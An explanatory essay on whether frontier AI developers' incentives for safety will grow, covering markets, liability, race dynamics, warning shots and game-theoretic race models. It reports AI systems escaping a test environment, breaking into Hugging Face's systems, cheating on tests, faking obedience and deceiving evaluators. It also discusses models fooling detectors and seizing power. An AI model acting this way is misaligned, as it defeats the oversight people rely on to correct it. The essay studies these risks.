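# Will Powerful AI Developers Have Stronger Incentives for Safety in the Future Than They Have Now?

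## What it means for a developer to have an incentive for safety

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of their time. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies have continued to build more powerful systems since then.

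A developer has an incentive for safety when it would itself benefit, or avoid a loss, by making its systems safer or releasing them later. People are often calm about AI because they expect this incentive to grow once the danger is plain, and expect the companies and governments in charge to become more careful as a result. Whether they are right depends on what the incentive consists of and what it has to outweigh.

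### Who decides, and why their incentives count

Three groups mostly determine how fast frontier AI advances. The developers' leaders choose what to train and when to release it. Investors pay for the computing power and can take their money elsewhere if a company falls behind. The governments that host the developers, especially those of the United States and China, can restrict a model, support it or leave it alone.

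All of them stand to gain from speed. Roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and American policymakers fear that a slowdown at home would let China take the lead. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the same pressure on governments in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped prepare. A country that thinks others are skipping safety measures may hesitate to adopt measures that slow its own developers.

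Developers also have stated values, some of them strict. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and release of its models for as long as safety required. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, as quoted in Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). The same article put the company's commitments for computing capacity and infrastructure at about $895 billion, with some $70 billion due within 12 months. Revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, so a full year at that rate would roughly match the coming year's commitments. The $81 billion raised in the share sale gives Anthropic some financial room, but a long pause would still reduce the income it needs to meet those commitments.

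The promise may still be sincere, but it does not bind the chief executive's successor or his rivals, and outsiders cannot tell how firm it is until keeping it requires a sacrifice. Amodei had described this difficulty in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay that Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei expected the commercial race to intensify and make it harder for companies to focus on the danger of AI systems acting on their own, and he saw legislation as the only solution.

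### Markets, liability law and regulation

On the standard account, which predates the current AI boom, a company's incentive for safety comes from market forces, liability law and regulation. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) gave this account in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, and all three listed OpenAI as their affiliation.

Market forces encourage safety when customers know which product is safer and care about it, because they then pay less for the riskier one or avoid it. A bad accident also damages a company's reputation. Liability law lets injured people sue, so a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to prevent the injury. Regulation can act earlier, because a government can ban an unsafe product before anyone gets hurt.

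Askell and colleagues thought all of this weaker for AI than for other industries, and gave five reasons:

- Customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, any more than they can check aviation software.
- Companies and regulators may not know either, since nobody can fully explain why a neural network (the kind of program behind modern AI) produces a given output. A company that overrates its own system will spend too little on making it safe.
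- Much of the harm is likely to fall on people who neither make the system nor buy it.
- Good rules are hard to write for a technology that demands so much technical knowledge of regulators, and companies can move to another country.
- AI may advance so quickly that a developer gains an enormous advantage before buyers or courts have reacted at all.

They add in a footnote that a company's ability to pay may cap its expected cost from a catastrophic failure. Damages equal to a firm's worth would already bankrupt it, so damages ten times as large would affect its plans little more. The threat of a lawsuit therefore matters least for the largest accidents.

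The paper deliberately studies a bad case by treating companies as if profit were their only motive. It explicitly rejects this as a description of real companies and warns that the assumption can become self-fulfilling. Staff and managers who care about the public also push companies towards safety.

More recent work supports parts of this picture. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice. The agencies bear the cost of the mistakes, and competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A safer model also lets the supplier charge higher access fees, but it may still spend too little on safety because the fees give it only part of the benefit. The market therefore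 gives the developer some incentive for safety, even if customers never blame it directly. However, Tsoy limits the model to lower-impact errors, and near-term access fees would not reflect the risk of a catastrophe.

Bengio and colleagues call it uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. Victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the developer, the firm that builds an application, the firm that deploys it and the user. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that developers are unlikely to face liability for various harms that arise when many AI systems interact, because causation would be so hard to prove.

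Other industries show that these weaknesses are not inevitable. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they generally don't compete by skipping trials. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that regulation, liability and market pressure already penalize drug companies for unsafe products. Six years later, Grey and Segerie (2025) made the same comparison in *The AI Risk Spectrum* and found that AI still lacked these pressures: approval procedures were minimal or absent for most uses, liability law was underdeveloped, and customers struggled to assess safety. A few jurisdictions have since begun to turn voluntary practices into law.

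### Harm to others, and pressure from rivals

Two mechanisms do most of the work in explaining why a developer might take more risk than the public would accept.

One is the externality, the harm from an action that falls on other people and so does not enter the actor's own calculation. Askell and colleagues use the example of car brakes. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. If the brakes had failed, the victims could have included pedestrians and other drivers, who did not choose the car and could not have paid extra for a safer one. Bengio and colleagues give an AI example, in which someone uses a system to make sexual images of a person without that person's consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that does not appear in the developer's accounts. They add that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse,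 delayed or hard to trace to their source.

The other mechanism is race dynamics, the pressure on each competitor to move faster and accept more risk because rivals may get ahead. Suppose two developers each plan three months of safety testing before a release. One drops the testing to get to market first, and the other drops it too because it fears losing customers. Neither has gained on the other, and both have released a less tested system than they wanted to. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem today, in which a developer that delays a model for further testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

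The strength of this pressure depends on how much a developer gains by being first. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers to a market often do better than pioneers, since they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that developers are less likely to race at the expense of safety when this is true. The developers' own staff seem to think latecomers don't have this advantage in AI today. More than 1,200 of them, at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and elsewhere, signed a statement in July 2026 called "Pacing the Frontier", and Axios quotes signatories who say "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone.

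### A decision rule

The pieces fit into a simple rule. Suppose a developer can release a powerful system now or hold it back for a year of safety work. Write *G* for what the developer gains by going now, *L* for the developer's own loss if a catastrophe happens, and *Δp* for the amount by which waiting lowers the probability of that catastrophe. Waiting costs the developer *G* and saves it, on average, *Δp* × *L*. So it slows down when

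*Δp* × *L* > *G*, or equivalently when *Δp* > *G* / *L*.

The hurdle, *G* / *L*, is the smallest cut in risk that makes waiting worthwhile for the developer. The table applies the rule to a developer today and to the same developer some years later. All the numbers are invented.

| | Today | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from speed (*G*) | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| Developer's own loss in a catastrophe (*L*) | $1 trillion | $2 trillion |
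| Cut in risk needed before waiting pays (*G* / *L*) | 2 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Expected saving if waiting cuts the risk by 3 points | $30 billion | $60 billion |
| What the developer does in that case | Waits | Goes ahead |

The developer is less careful later, even though it has twice as much to lose, because the reward for speed has grown fivefold. If the danger has also grown, so that a year's delay removes 6 percentage points of risk, the expected saving is $120 billion and the developer waits. A larger stake therefore doesn't guarantee more caution. The developer's incentive also depends on how fast the stake grows relative to the reward for speed, and on how much risk a delay removes.

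A company could plausibly lose this much. CNA's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* puts Anthropic's market value at roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of its first trading day. There are no reliable figures for *Δp*.

*L* covers only the developer's own loss, so the rule leaves out externalities. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the world $50 trillion, again an invented number, and waiting cuts its probability by one percentage point. Waiting then saves the world $500 billion in expectation, but it saves today's developer only $10 billion. The developer gains $20 billion by going ahead now, so it doesn't wait.

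Racing against a close rival raises *G*, because a year's delay may lose customers for good. It also shrinks *Δp*, because the rival's system may cause the same catastrophe even if everyone else holds back. If waiting removes no risk at all, *L* makes no difference, however large it is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) formally derives a similar result for a catastrophe that strikes every competitor alike.

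The rule is crude because it treats the developer as a single decision-maker who values every dollar equally. It also counts the gain from speed as certain, though a catastrophe might wipe that out too, and it ignores non-financial losses, such as a founder's own death in the catastrophe. Still, the rule separates three questions that people easily confuse.

- Are incentives for safety stronger than today in absolute terms? In the table they are: with a 3-point cut in risk, the saving from waiting doubles from $30 billion to $60 billion.
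- Are they stronger relative to the gain from speed? In the table they are weaker, since the saving falls from 1.5 times the gain to 0.6 times.
- Are they strong enough for the danger? A developer can pass its own test and leave the world badly exposed. If waiting cuts the risk from 10% to 4%, the later developer clears its 5-point hurdle and waits, and a 4% chance of catastrophe remains. An incentive that becomes strong only after the catastrophe fails this question too.

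### What can change the calculation

Decision-makers act on their own estimate of *Δp*, which may be far from the truth. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could make them take a larger danger seriously, mainly by raising that estimate. One possible example is OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that such events are more useful when they come early, while the systems involved are easier to control and researchers have time to respond. It also cautions that attention may not be enough to solve a hard technical problem, and that more capable systems may produce fewer warning shots whether or not they are safer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists which events would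 lead to useful changes as an open research question.

A repercussion is a cost that someone imposes on a developer because of unsafe conduct. For example, customers may leave, a court may award damages, a government may fine the company or restrict its product, or staff may resign. Repercussions lower the net gain from speed, and they can do this even if the developer dismisses the risk of catastrophe. If today's developer in the table expected $5 billion in such costs from rushing, its gain would fall to $15 billion and its hurdle would fall from 2 points to 1.5.

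Neither helps much if the developer already wants to slow down and cannot. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Experts told Nolan that a company acting alone would lose ground to less careful rivals, and that developers want a neutral party to verify that everyone has slowed down at the same time. Grey and Segerie had similarly argued that a company may sincerely intend to keep its safety standards but cannot credibly assure the others that it will without outside enforcement. A developer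 in that position would need a way to check what its rivals are doing, and a heavier fine would do little to help.

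## The argument that incentives will strengthen, and the objections to it

As the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" show, developers can be worried and still not slow down. The later-correction argument, the claim that powerful actors will become more careful early enough to avoid a catastrophe, therefore needs more than growing concern. It has four premises:

1. People can see the danger before it is irreversible.
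2. Visible danger makes carelessness more costly for those in charge.
3. That cost grows faster than the gain from speed.
4. Those in charge can still act in time.

Seeing the danger means having a fair estimate of *Δp* in the decision rule. Losses from carelessness increase *L* or reduce *G*, which the rule compares. The rule doesn't cover acting in time, because it assumes that a developer can wait. The conclusion needs all four premises. For example, people could see the danger clearly and suffer heavily for ignoring it, but still respond too late.

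### Two versions of the argument

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley and later a researcher at Google DeepMind, made the case in August 2019. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he estimated a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further effort from those who worry most about the long-term future. He called the number extremely rough, and it excluded other dangers, such as deliberate misuse. His main reason was that AI would improve gradually, so systems would fail in small ways before they could fail in fatal ones, and researchers would learn from the small failures. He also expected the institutions building AI to be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

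Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, base their argument more on ordinary business incentives than on fear of extinction. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that market forces will keep people in control of AI systems because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They want regulation where market forces are not enough. Shah later made a similar commercial point in 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, saying that developers already had the capabilities for many useful products and that the bottleneck was making sure the models did good things and not bad ones.

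The commercial version of the argument doesn't require companies to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. But it covers fewer faults, because customers reject a product for faults they can notice. They give a developer little reason to fix a fault that appears only once the system is powerful.

### Will people see the danger in time?

Shah could not picture AI causing extinction without deceiving people. He said he would be "very surprised" if nobody had noticed deception earlier, in a system too weak to do lasting harm. Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations test a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

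The main objection is that a system might behave well only until it is powerful. Suppose a system has a goal that its developers did not intend, and can tell that they are testing it. They will retrain or scrap it if it misbehaves, and release it with more access to the world if it behaves well. A system that plans ahead would therefore behave well in the test whatever its goal was, so passing would be weak evidence of what it would do later. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* makes this argument. Carlsmith expects people to catch crude deception in crude systems, but doubts that this prepares them for deception by systems much cleverer than they are.

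Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers already test for it and can examine the inside of a model, and better AI helps them detect it. Carlsmith answers that a deceptive system would benefit from making its developers believe they had solved the problem.

Shah's prediction has held up so far. By 2025, researchers had caught several leading models deceiving people. This shows that some systems reveal the problem early, but it can't show that all of them do, because researchers would have no record of a deception they missed.

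Even when people see a warning sign, they may not agree on what it means. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for halting the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), discuss this problem in an online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?* They list models that faked obedience, cheated on coding problems or tried to escape their servers, and they describe the world's response as "a collective shrug". Each case was easy to dismiss because the models misbehaved only some of the time, in contrived laboratory settings, and may only have been playing a role. They argue that by the time a system tries harder, the attempt will no longer be news. The Hugging Face incident drew much more attention a year later, so the indifference did not last. Still, the gradual progress that Shah relies on gives people time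 to get used to the danger as well as to correct it.

People also disagree about what developers do once they notice a fault. Shah expected them to fix the cause and not just the symptom. He gave the example of fairness, where a great deal of research followed after someone noticed that AI systems were unfair. Developers kept deploying the systems in the meantime, which he thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example is therefore weak evidence of how developers would respond to a danger that required them to stop deployment.

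Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with spaceflight. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They could do this because they understood every component. AI developers don't understand a model's internals nearly as well, so they retrain it until the bad behaviour becomes rare. *People will try to make ASI*, a dialogue about artificial superintelligence, describes the worst version of this practice, in which a developer keeps training a model until a danger detector stops lighting up, and may only have taught the model to fool the detector.

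Scott Alexander made the objection through satire in a 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He was answering the economics blogger Nicholas Decker, who had compared AI safety with aviation safety, arguing that engineers make flying safe without a grand theory of crashes, by fixing metal fatigue and other faults one at a time. In Alexander's story, Decker falls into Hell and becomes the slave of demons who are stronger than he is but very slow. They beat him when he makes mistakes or tries to escape, and he learns to do neither. The demons, who number about ten thousand, then plan to create ten million human slaves with superhuman strength. Decker asks how they will prevent a revolt. One demon answers that beatings have always worked. Another says that nobody can learn to control stronger slaves without first having some. A third expects insurance to solve the problem, because premiums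 will rise for traders who train their slaves badly. When Decker suggests that slaves might obey while they are weak and revolt once they are strong, the demon hits him for thinking it and considers the matter closed.

The story assumes that an AI system would have some motive to revolt, which Decker would deny. Alexander's evidence that AI differs from aircraft in this respect is the Hugging Face incident, in which hundreds of AI agents worked together to cheat on a test. He claims only that nobody can now rule such motives out. He also concedes that the agents made little effort to hide from people, and that early research suggests cheating learned in one kind of training doesn't immediately spread to other situations. At that level of capability, people could still see failures and learn from them by trial and error.

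### Does visible danger make carelessness expensive?

Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest example. Cruise expanded more aggressively than its competitor Waymo and had a worse safety record. It lost its licence, fell behind, and was due to close in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that poor safety contributed to both failures. However, four companies are a small sample, and the fourth, Tesla, had also been aggressive, with consequences that were not yet clear.

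They contrast social media with cars. When a car hits a pedestrian, it is clear which company made the car. People blame recommendation algorithms for many social harms, but researchers still dispute the link, regulators have been slow, and competition from TikTok has pushed other companies to rely on such algorithms even more.

A further difficulty is that AI has never caused a catastrophe. Insurers set prices from past losses, officials justify new rules by pointing to past victims, and managers remember the last accident. None of them has a past case of people permanently losing control of AI, so they must act on an argument about the future. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio thinks that when a risk is this uncertain, a group of developers can easily deceive themselves into believing they will find a good enough solution.

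The usual penalties would also not follow the worst outcome, because no judge, customer or shareholder would be left to punish a company whose product killed everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, writing that a careless company might be so powerful that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation, since "it might take down civilization with it".

The remaining incentive is decision-makers' fear for their own lives, which was Shah's point. In 2026 some advocates of AI safety applied it to politicians. They argued that governments could wait for a disaster before regulating most industries because the disaster would kill other people, but that AI threatens the politicians themselves, so they may treat it as they would a possible war. Governments likewise understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one.

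The nuclear example is less reassuring than it sounds. The American government responded to that early insight by building the bomb as fast as it could, because it feared that Germany would build one first. Personal danger also didn't make the weapons safe afterwards. *People will try to make ASI* describes the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose warning system reported five incoming American missiles in 1983. He told his commanders that it was a false alarm before he knew whether it was.

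### Do people need a warning shot?

Many people who work on AI policy assume that governments will do nothing until an AI system causes a disaster, and some openly hope for a small one. Others replied in 2026 that a disaster isn't necessary. They pointed out that concern had grown quickly since the start of the year without mass casualties, and that job losses could turn voters against AI before any system escaped control.

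Others doubt that a disaster would help. It would have to happen early enough, and people would have to recognise that AI had caused it and respond by restraining AI. A pandemic could easily meet none of these conditions. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and investigators might likewise never establish that someone had designed a virus with a chatbot's help. Governments might be too busy with the outbreak to regulate anything, and they would probably use AI to search for a vaccine. After a cyberattack on a power grid, the public might blame a hostile state and demand better AI for defence.

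Yudkowsky and Soares add that any disaster which people survive and understand will almost certainly come from a fairly weak system, since a superintelligent one would not make clumsy mistakes. People may then blame the disaster on the system's weakness. For example, if a terrorist tricked a model into helping with a weapon, its developer could argue that a smarter model would have seen through the trick. Yudkowsky and Soares cite COVID-19 as evidence that even millions of deaths may not change policy. The pandemic had not led to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although experts could not rule out a laboratory leak. They also note that after the attacks of September 2001, the American government toppled the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. They conclude that a shock helps people who have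 a plan ready, so advocates should prepare one now.

That advice makes sense even to someone who thinks warning shots are unnecessary, since both sides want more advocacy today. They disagree more about whether it is always good to prevent small failures.

### An equilibrium between failures and safety spending

According to a 2026 argument made after the Hugging Face incident, visible failures and safety spending keep each other in balance. As AI systems become more capable, they become harder to control. If safety work doesn't keep pace, more failures become visible. These alarm companies, governments and the public, who then spend more on safety or demand that others do. Failures become rarer, the alarm fades, and spending stops growing. On this account, the incident happened because OpenAI's safety effort had not kept pace with its models' abilities.

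Suppose that 100 units of safety work would prevent every failure, and that each missing unit leads to one failure a year. Suppose also that people tolerate ten visible failures a year, and spend more on safety when there are more failures than that and less when there are fewer. Safety work then settles at 90 units.

Now a charity pays for five more units of the same kind of work. Failures fall to five, so companies feel less pressure and cut five units of their own. The total returns to 90, so the charity has mostly saved the companies money.

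Hiding failures without preventing them is worse. If five failures are hidden each year, people see only five of the ten that occur, and spending gradually falls until they see ten again. By then safety work has fallen to 85 units and there are 15 failures a year. A technique that only makes a model look well behaved can therefore reduce the work done to make it safe.

More capable systems raise the level at which spending settles. If the next generation needs 130 units, the old 90 will leave 40 failures a year, and spending will climb towards 120. This illustrates the later-correction argument, which works as long as each failure is survivable. Ten failures a year remain even at the new balance, because people need to see some failures to keep up the effort.

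The mechanism therefore stops working once systems are able to take over. Poor safety would then lead to a takeover rather than another warning, and nobody could respond by spending more on safety. Before that point, on this argument, preventing small visible failures may do slight harm, because it removes warnings that could have led to a treaty. After that point, catching misbehaving systems inside the company becomes vital. Nobody knows when systems will reach that point.

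The balance doesn't apply to work that doesn't affect how many failures people see, such as research on how to verify a treaty, more ambitious attempts to solve the underlying control problem, and campaigning for new laws. Effort also probably falls less readily than the model implies. Laws passed after an accident usually stay in force when accidents become rarer, so some of the gain could last.

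### Can the cost outgrow the prize?

Shah did not think the prize would lead anyone to race without regard for safety. He told AI Impacts that each side in a nuclear stand-off needs to be able to hurt the other, whereas an AI catastrophe would also destroy whoever caused it. He expected developers to take much less risk for that reason, even if China and the United States both believed that the winner would take everything. He also doubted that there would be a point at which one side wins, because if capabilities improve steadily, a country that is slightly behind is only slightly weaker.

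Carlsmith sees a stronger pull toward using dangerous systems, because the abilities that make them dangerous also make them useful. He imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees cleverer than humans and keep them in a laboratory. The chimpanzees will design vaccines and win elections for anyone who gives them food and entertainment, but they would seize power if they could. During a pandemic, even people who understood the risk would feel great pressure to use them, and anyone who refused would fall behind competitors who did not. With AI, the prize may be far larger than any earlier one, and Bengio mentions estimates in the quadrillions of dollars.

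The decision-maker's possible loss, by contrast, is limited. A chief executive who already believes a catastrophe would kill him has little more to lose as the systems become more powerful. After that, greater danger can make him more careful only if it raises his estimate of how much a delay would reduce the risk. That estimate may stay small for any single decision. Suppose each release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. Most executives could accept that risk for a large enough reward, but after 1,000 such releases the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5%. Carlsmith also notes that people have often knowingly risked their lives for power, for their country or for a scientific discovery.

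Shah's reasoning therefore applies best to a leader who believes his own choice will decide whether everyone survives, and much less to one who thinks he is adding a small risk to a large one that others have already created.

*People will try to make ASI* predicts that companies and governments will treat most signs of danger as a reason to hurry, because a frightening technology would be worse in a rival's hands. If so, an alarming event would strengthen developers' incentives both to be careful and to be first.

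Narayanan and Kapoor list unusually large competitive benefits among the reasons their optimism might prove wrong. They still expect regulation to end most races between companies, as it has in other industries. They see little reason for countries to race, because a country that uses AI carelessly mostly suffers the accidents itself. They compare this with nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. But their analysis leaves out military AI, where governments may value being first the most.

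### Will there still be time to act?

Shah's optimism depended on progress being gradual. He put the chance of doom at about 70% if a system went from below human level to far above it within a week, though he trusted this number even less than his others. He also said that gradual progress need not be slow in calendar time, as long as people have time to correct each system before the next one arrives.

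Governments may need much more time than engineers. Bengio expects laws, regulatory bodies and treaties to take many years, if not decades. A developer might be able to repair its models during two years of steady, visible progress, but countries might need far longer to negotiate a treaty. Narayanan and Kapoor think the slow adoption of new technology will give governments some of the extra time they need, and in 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption of AI for tasks with serious consequences. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly.

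A company that has already paid for data centres and training will be reluctant to abandon a model because of a worrying test result. Dependence on AI could be an even greater obstacle to stopping. Even Shah thought it possible that people would gradually hand over work to AI systems until those systems ran the whole economy and humans had little say in it. This could happen without deception, and there might be no obvious moment to object.

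Carlsmith divides the route to catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability. One step is that people fail to correct the problem, and power-seeking by AI systems grows until humanity permanently loses control. He put this at 40%, assuming that the earlier steps, including high-impact failures, had already happened, so he thought people would more likely than not contain even serious failures. All six steps together came to about 5% by 2070, which the Alignment Newsletter called a lower bound because the steps leave out some routes to disaster. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later, according to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*.

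He argues that correction is possible only if people have at least as much power as the systems they are trying to correct, and if their solutions keep working as the systems improve. A fix that works on one generation of models may only delay the problem until the next.

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, thought correction would be much easier than Carlsmith supposed. He argued that the world already contains powerful agents with bad aims, and that they keep one another in check. He expected many AI systems to do the same, with some defending people against others. He also thought a frightening warning shot might lead to a moratorium, during which researchers could use weaker systems to learn to control stronger ones. As a last resort, the United States could stop shipments of computer chips or bomb data centres.

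Carlsmith replied to him that powerful AI systems could keep each other in check and still leave humans powerless, much as competition between humans has done little for chimpanzees. Their failures might also share a cause if nobody had learned how to build a safe system. He agreed that weaker systems could help to solve the problem. But the range of systems that could frighten the whole world into a moratorium without being able to take power "might be a narrow band". Bombing data centres would work only if people knew where the dangerous system was, and running a trained model takes much less computing power than training it. People might also leave smaller seizures of power uncorrected. The world might tolerate a system that copied itself onto the internet and quietly earned money there, as it tolerates other problems.

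Whether Aschenbrenner or Carlsmith is right depends on whether people and the tools they control can stay competitive with systems they don't control. Aschenbrenner largely assumed they can, and Carlsmith showed only that they might not.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan oppose strict limits on which models companies may release, partly because competitors would match a restricted model within months. They would rather prepare society to withstand misuse, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grid operators find weaknesses in their software. They admit that governments have done little of this, and warn that further delay could force governments into harsher and less effective measures. Their alternative therefore also depends on governments acting before the danger arrives.

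### What evidence would count

Shah said that case studies of how people handled earlier technologies could change his mind, and so could studies of how AI researchers deal with problems.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| People can see the danger before it is irreversible | Failures grow in small steps, and developers find the cause of each one | Models behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them, or serious failures stay hidden for months |
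| Visible danger makes carelessness more costly | Careless developers lose customers, staff, lawsuits or permission to operate | Sales and investment hold up after serious incidents |
| The cost grows faster than the gain from speed | Developers accept longer delays even as the revenue they give up increases | Delays get shorter as the prize grows, or rivals take the customers of a company that waits |
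| Those in charge can still act in time | Governments go from a clear warning to an enforced rule before much more capable systems appear | Rules arrive several generations of models late, or companies and governments can no longer manage without the systems they would need to switch off |

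## Game-theoretic models of developers in a race

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Economists have used it to work out what AI developers would do if they understood the danger and cared only about their own payoff. These models assume that people can see the danger in time. They test the next two steps of the later-correction argument: that visible danger makes carelessness harmful to the developer, and that this harm grows larger than the gain from speed.

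Most of the models are solved by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it. The two developers in the earlier example, who both dropped their safety testing, are in such an equilibrium because neither gains by restoring it alone.

### A race that happens once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013, published in a journal in 2016) presents an early model that economists still cite. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI avoids a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30%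 chance of causing one.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has only made a disaster more likely. The two effects balance at

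*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams therefore take less care when they have more rivals or dislike them more. They take more care when *μ* is high, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a case in which *μ* = 2. It gives the chance of a disaster.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
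|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows none of this has less reason to cut corners on safety, because it may already have won or lost. When every team knows all the capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but only if it limits its precautions to what its lead over the runner-up allows. If the two are nearly level, it takes almost no precautions.

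More teams usually mean more danger too. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Every team in this model knows exactly how dangerous its choice is, and five hostile teams still run a 67% risk, so understanding the danger is not enough to make competitors careful. However, the model rules out most forms of cooperation, because the teams choose only once and cannot respond to what their rivals do. Real developers, by contrast, release new AI models every few months and can see what their competitors release.

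### A race with time to respond

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) wrote *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* in September, shortly after Amodei called for developers to pace the frontier. They model a race in which competitors have time to respond, and ask when companies that care only about profit would slow to a safe speed without a government telling them to.

The model has two companies. At every moment, each chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold rises at a constant rate *g*, less than 1. The threshold could stand for the state of safety research or for how well institutions have prepared. There is no risk while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Once that company is above it, a disaster can happen at any time. The hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened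 yet, may grow with the company's distance above the threshold.

A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, a company's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's, where *α* is larger than *β*. Each company discounts future profits at rate *r*.

Suppose both companies start level with each other and with the safety threshold. If both race, their profits grow at *α* − *β*. If both pace, they move at speed *g*, stay exactly on the threshold and face no risk, but their profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*). They earn more by pacing together when

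effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The right-hand side is the growth the companies give up by slowing down. If the hazard is constant, the effective hazard equals it. If the hazard rises as the companies move away from the threshold, the effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable.

Suppose, for example, that *α* = 0.3, *β* = 0.2, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.15, with time in years and a constant hazard. The condition then requires a hazard of at least 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 a year. If both companies pace, their profits grow at 0.05 a year, so each is worth 1 / (0.15 − 0.05) = 10 times its current annual profit. If both race, each is worth 1 / (0.05 + hazard) times its current annual profit.

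| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 | Either (the borderline case) |
| 0.10 | 10 | 6.7 | Either |
| 0.20 | 10 | 4 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

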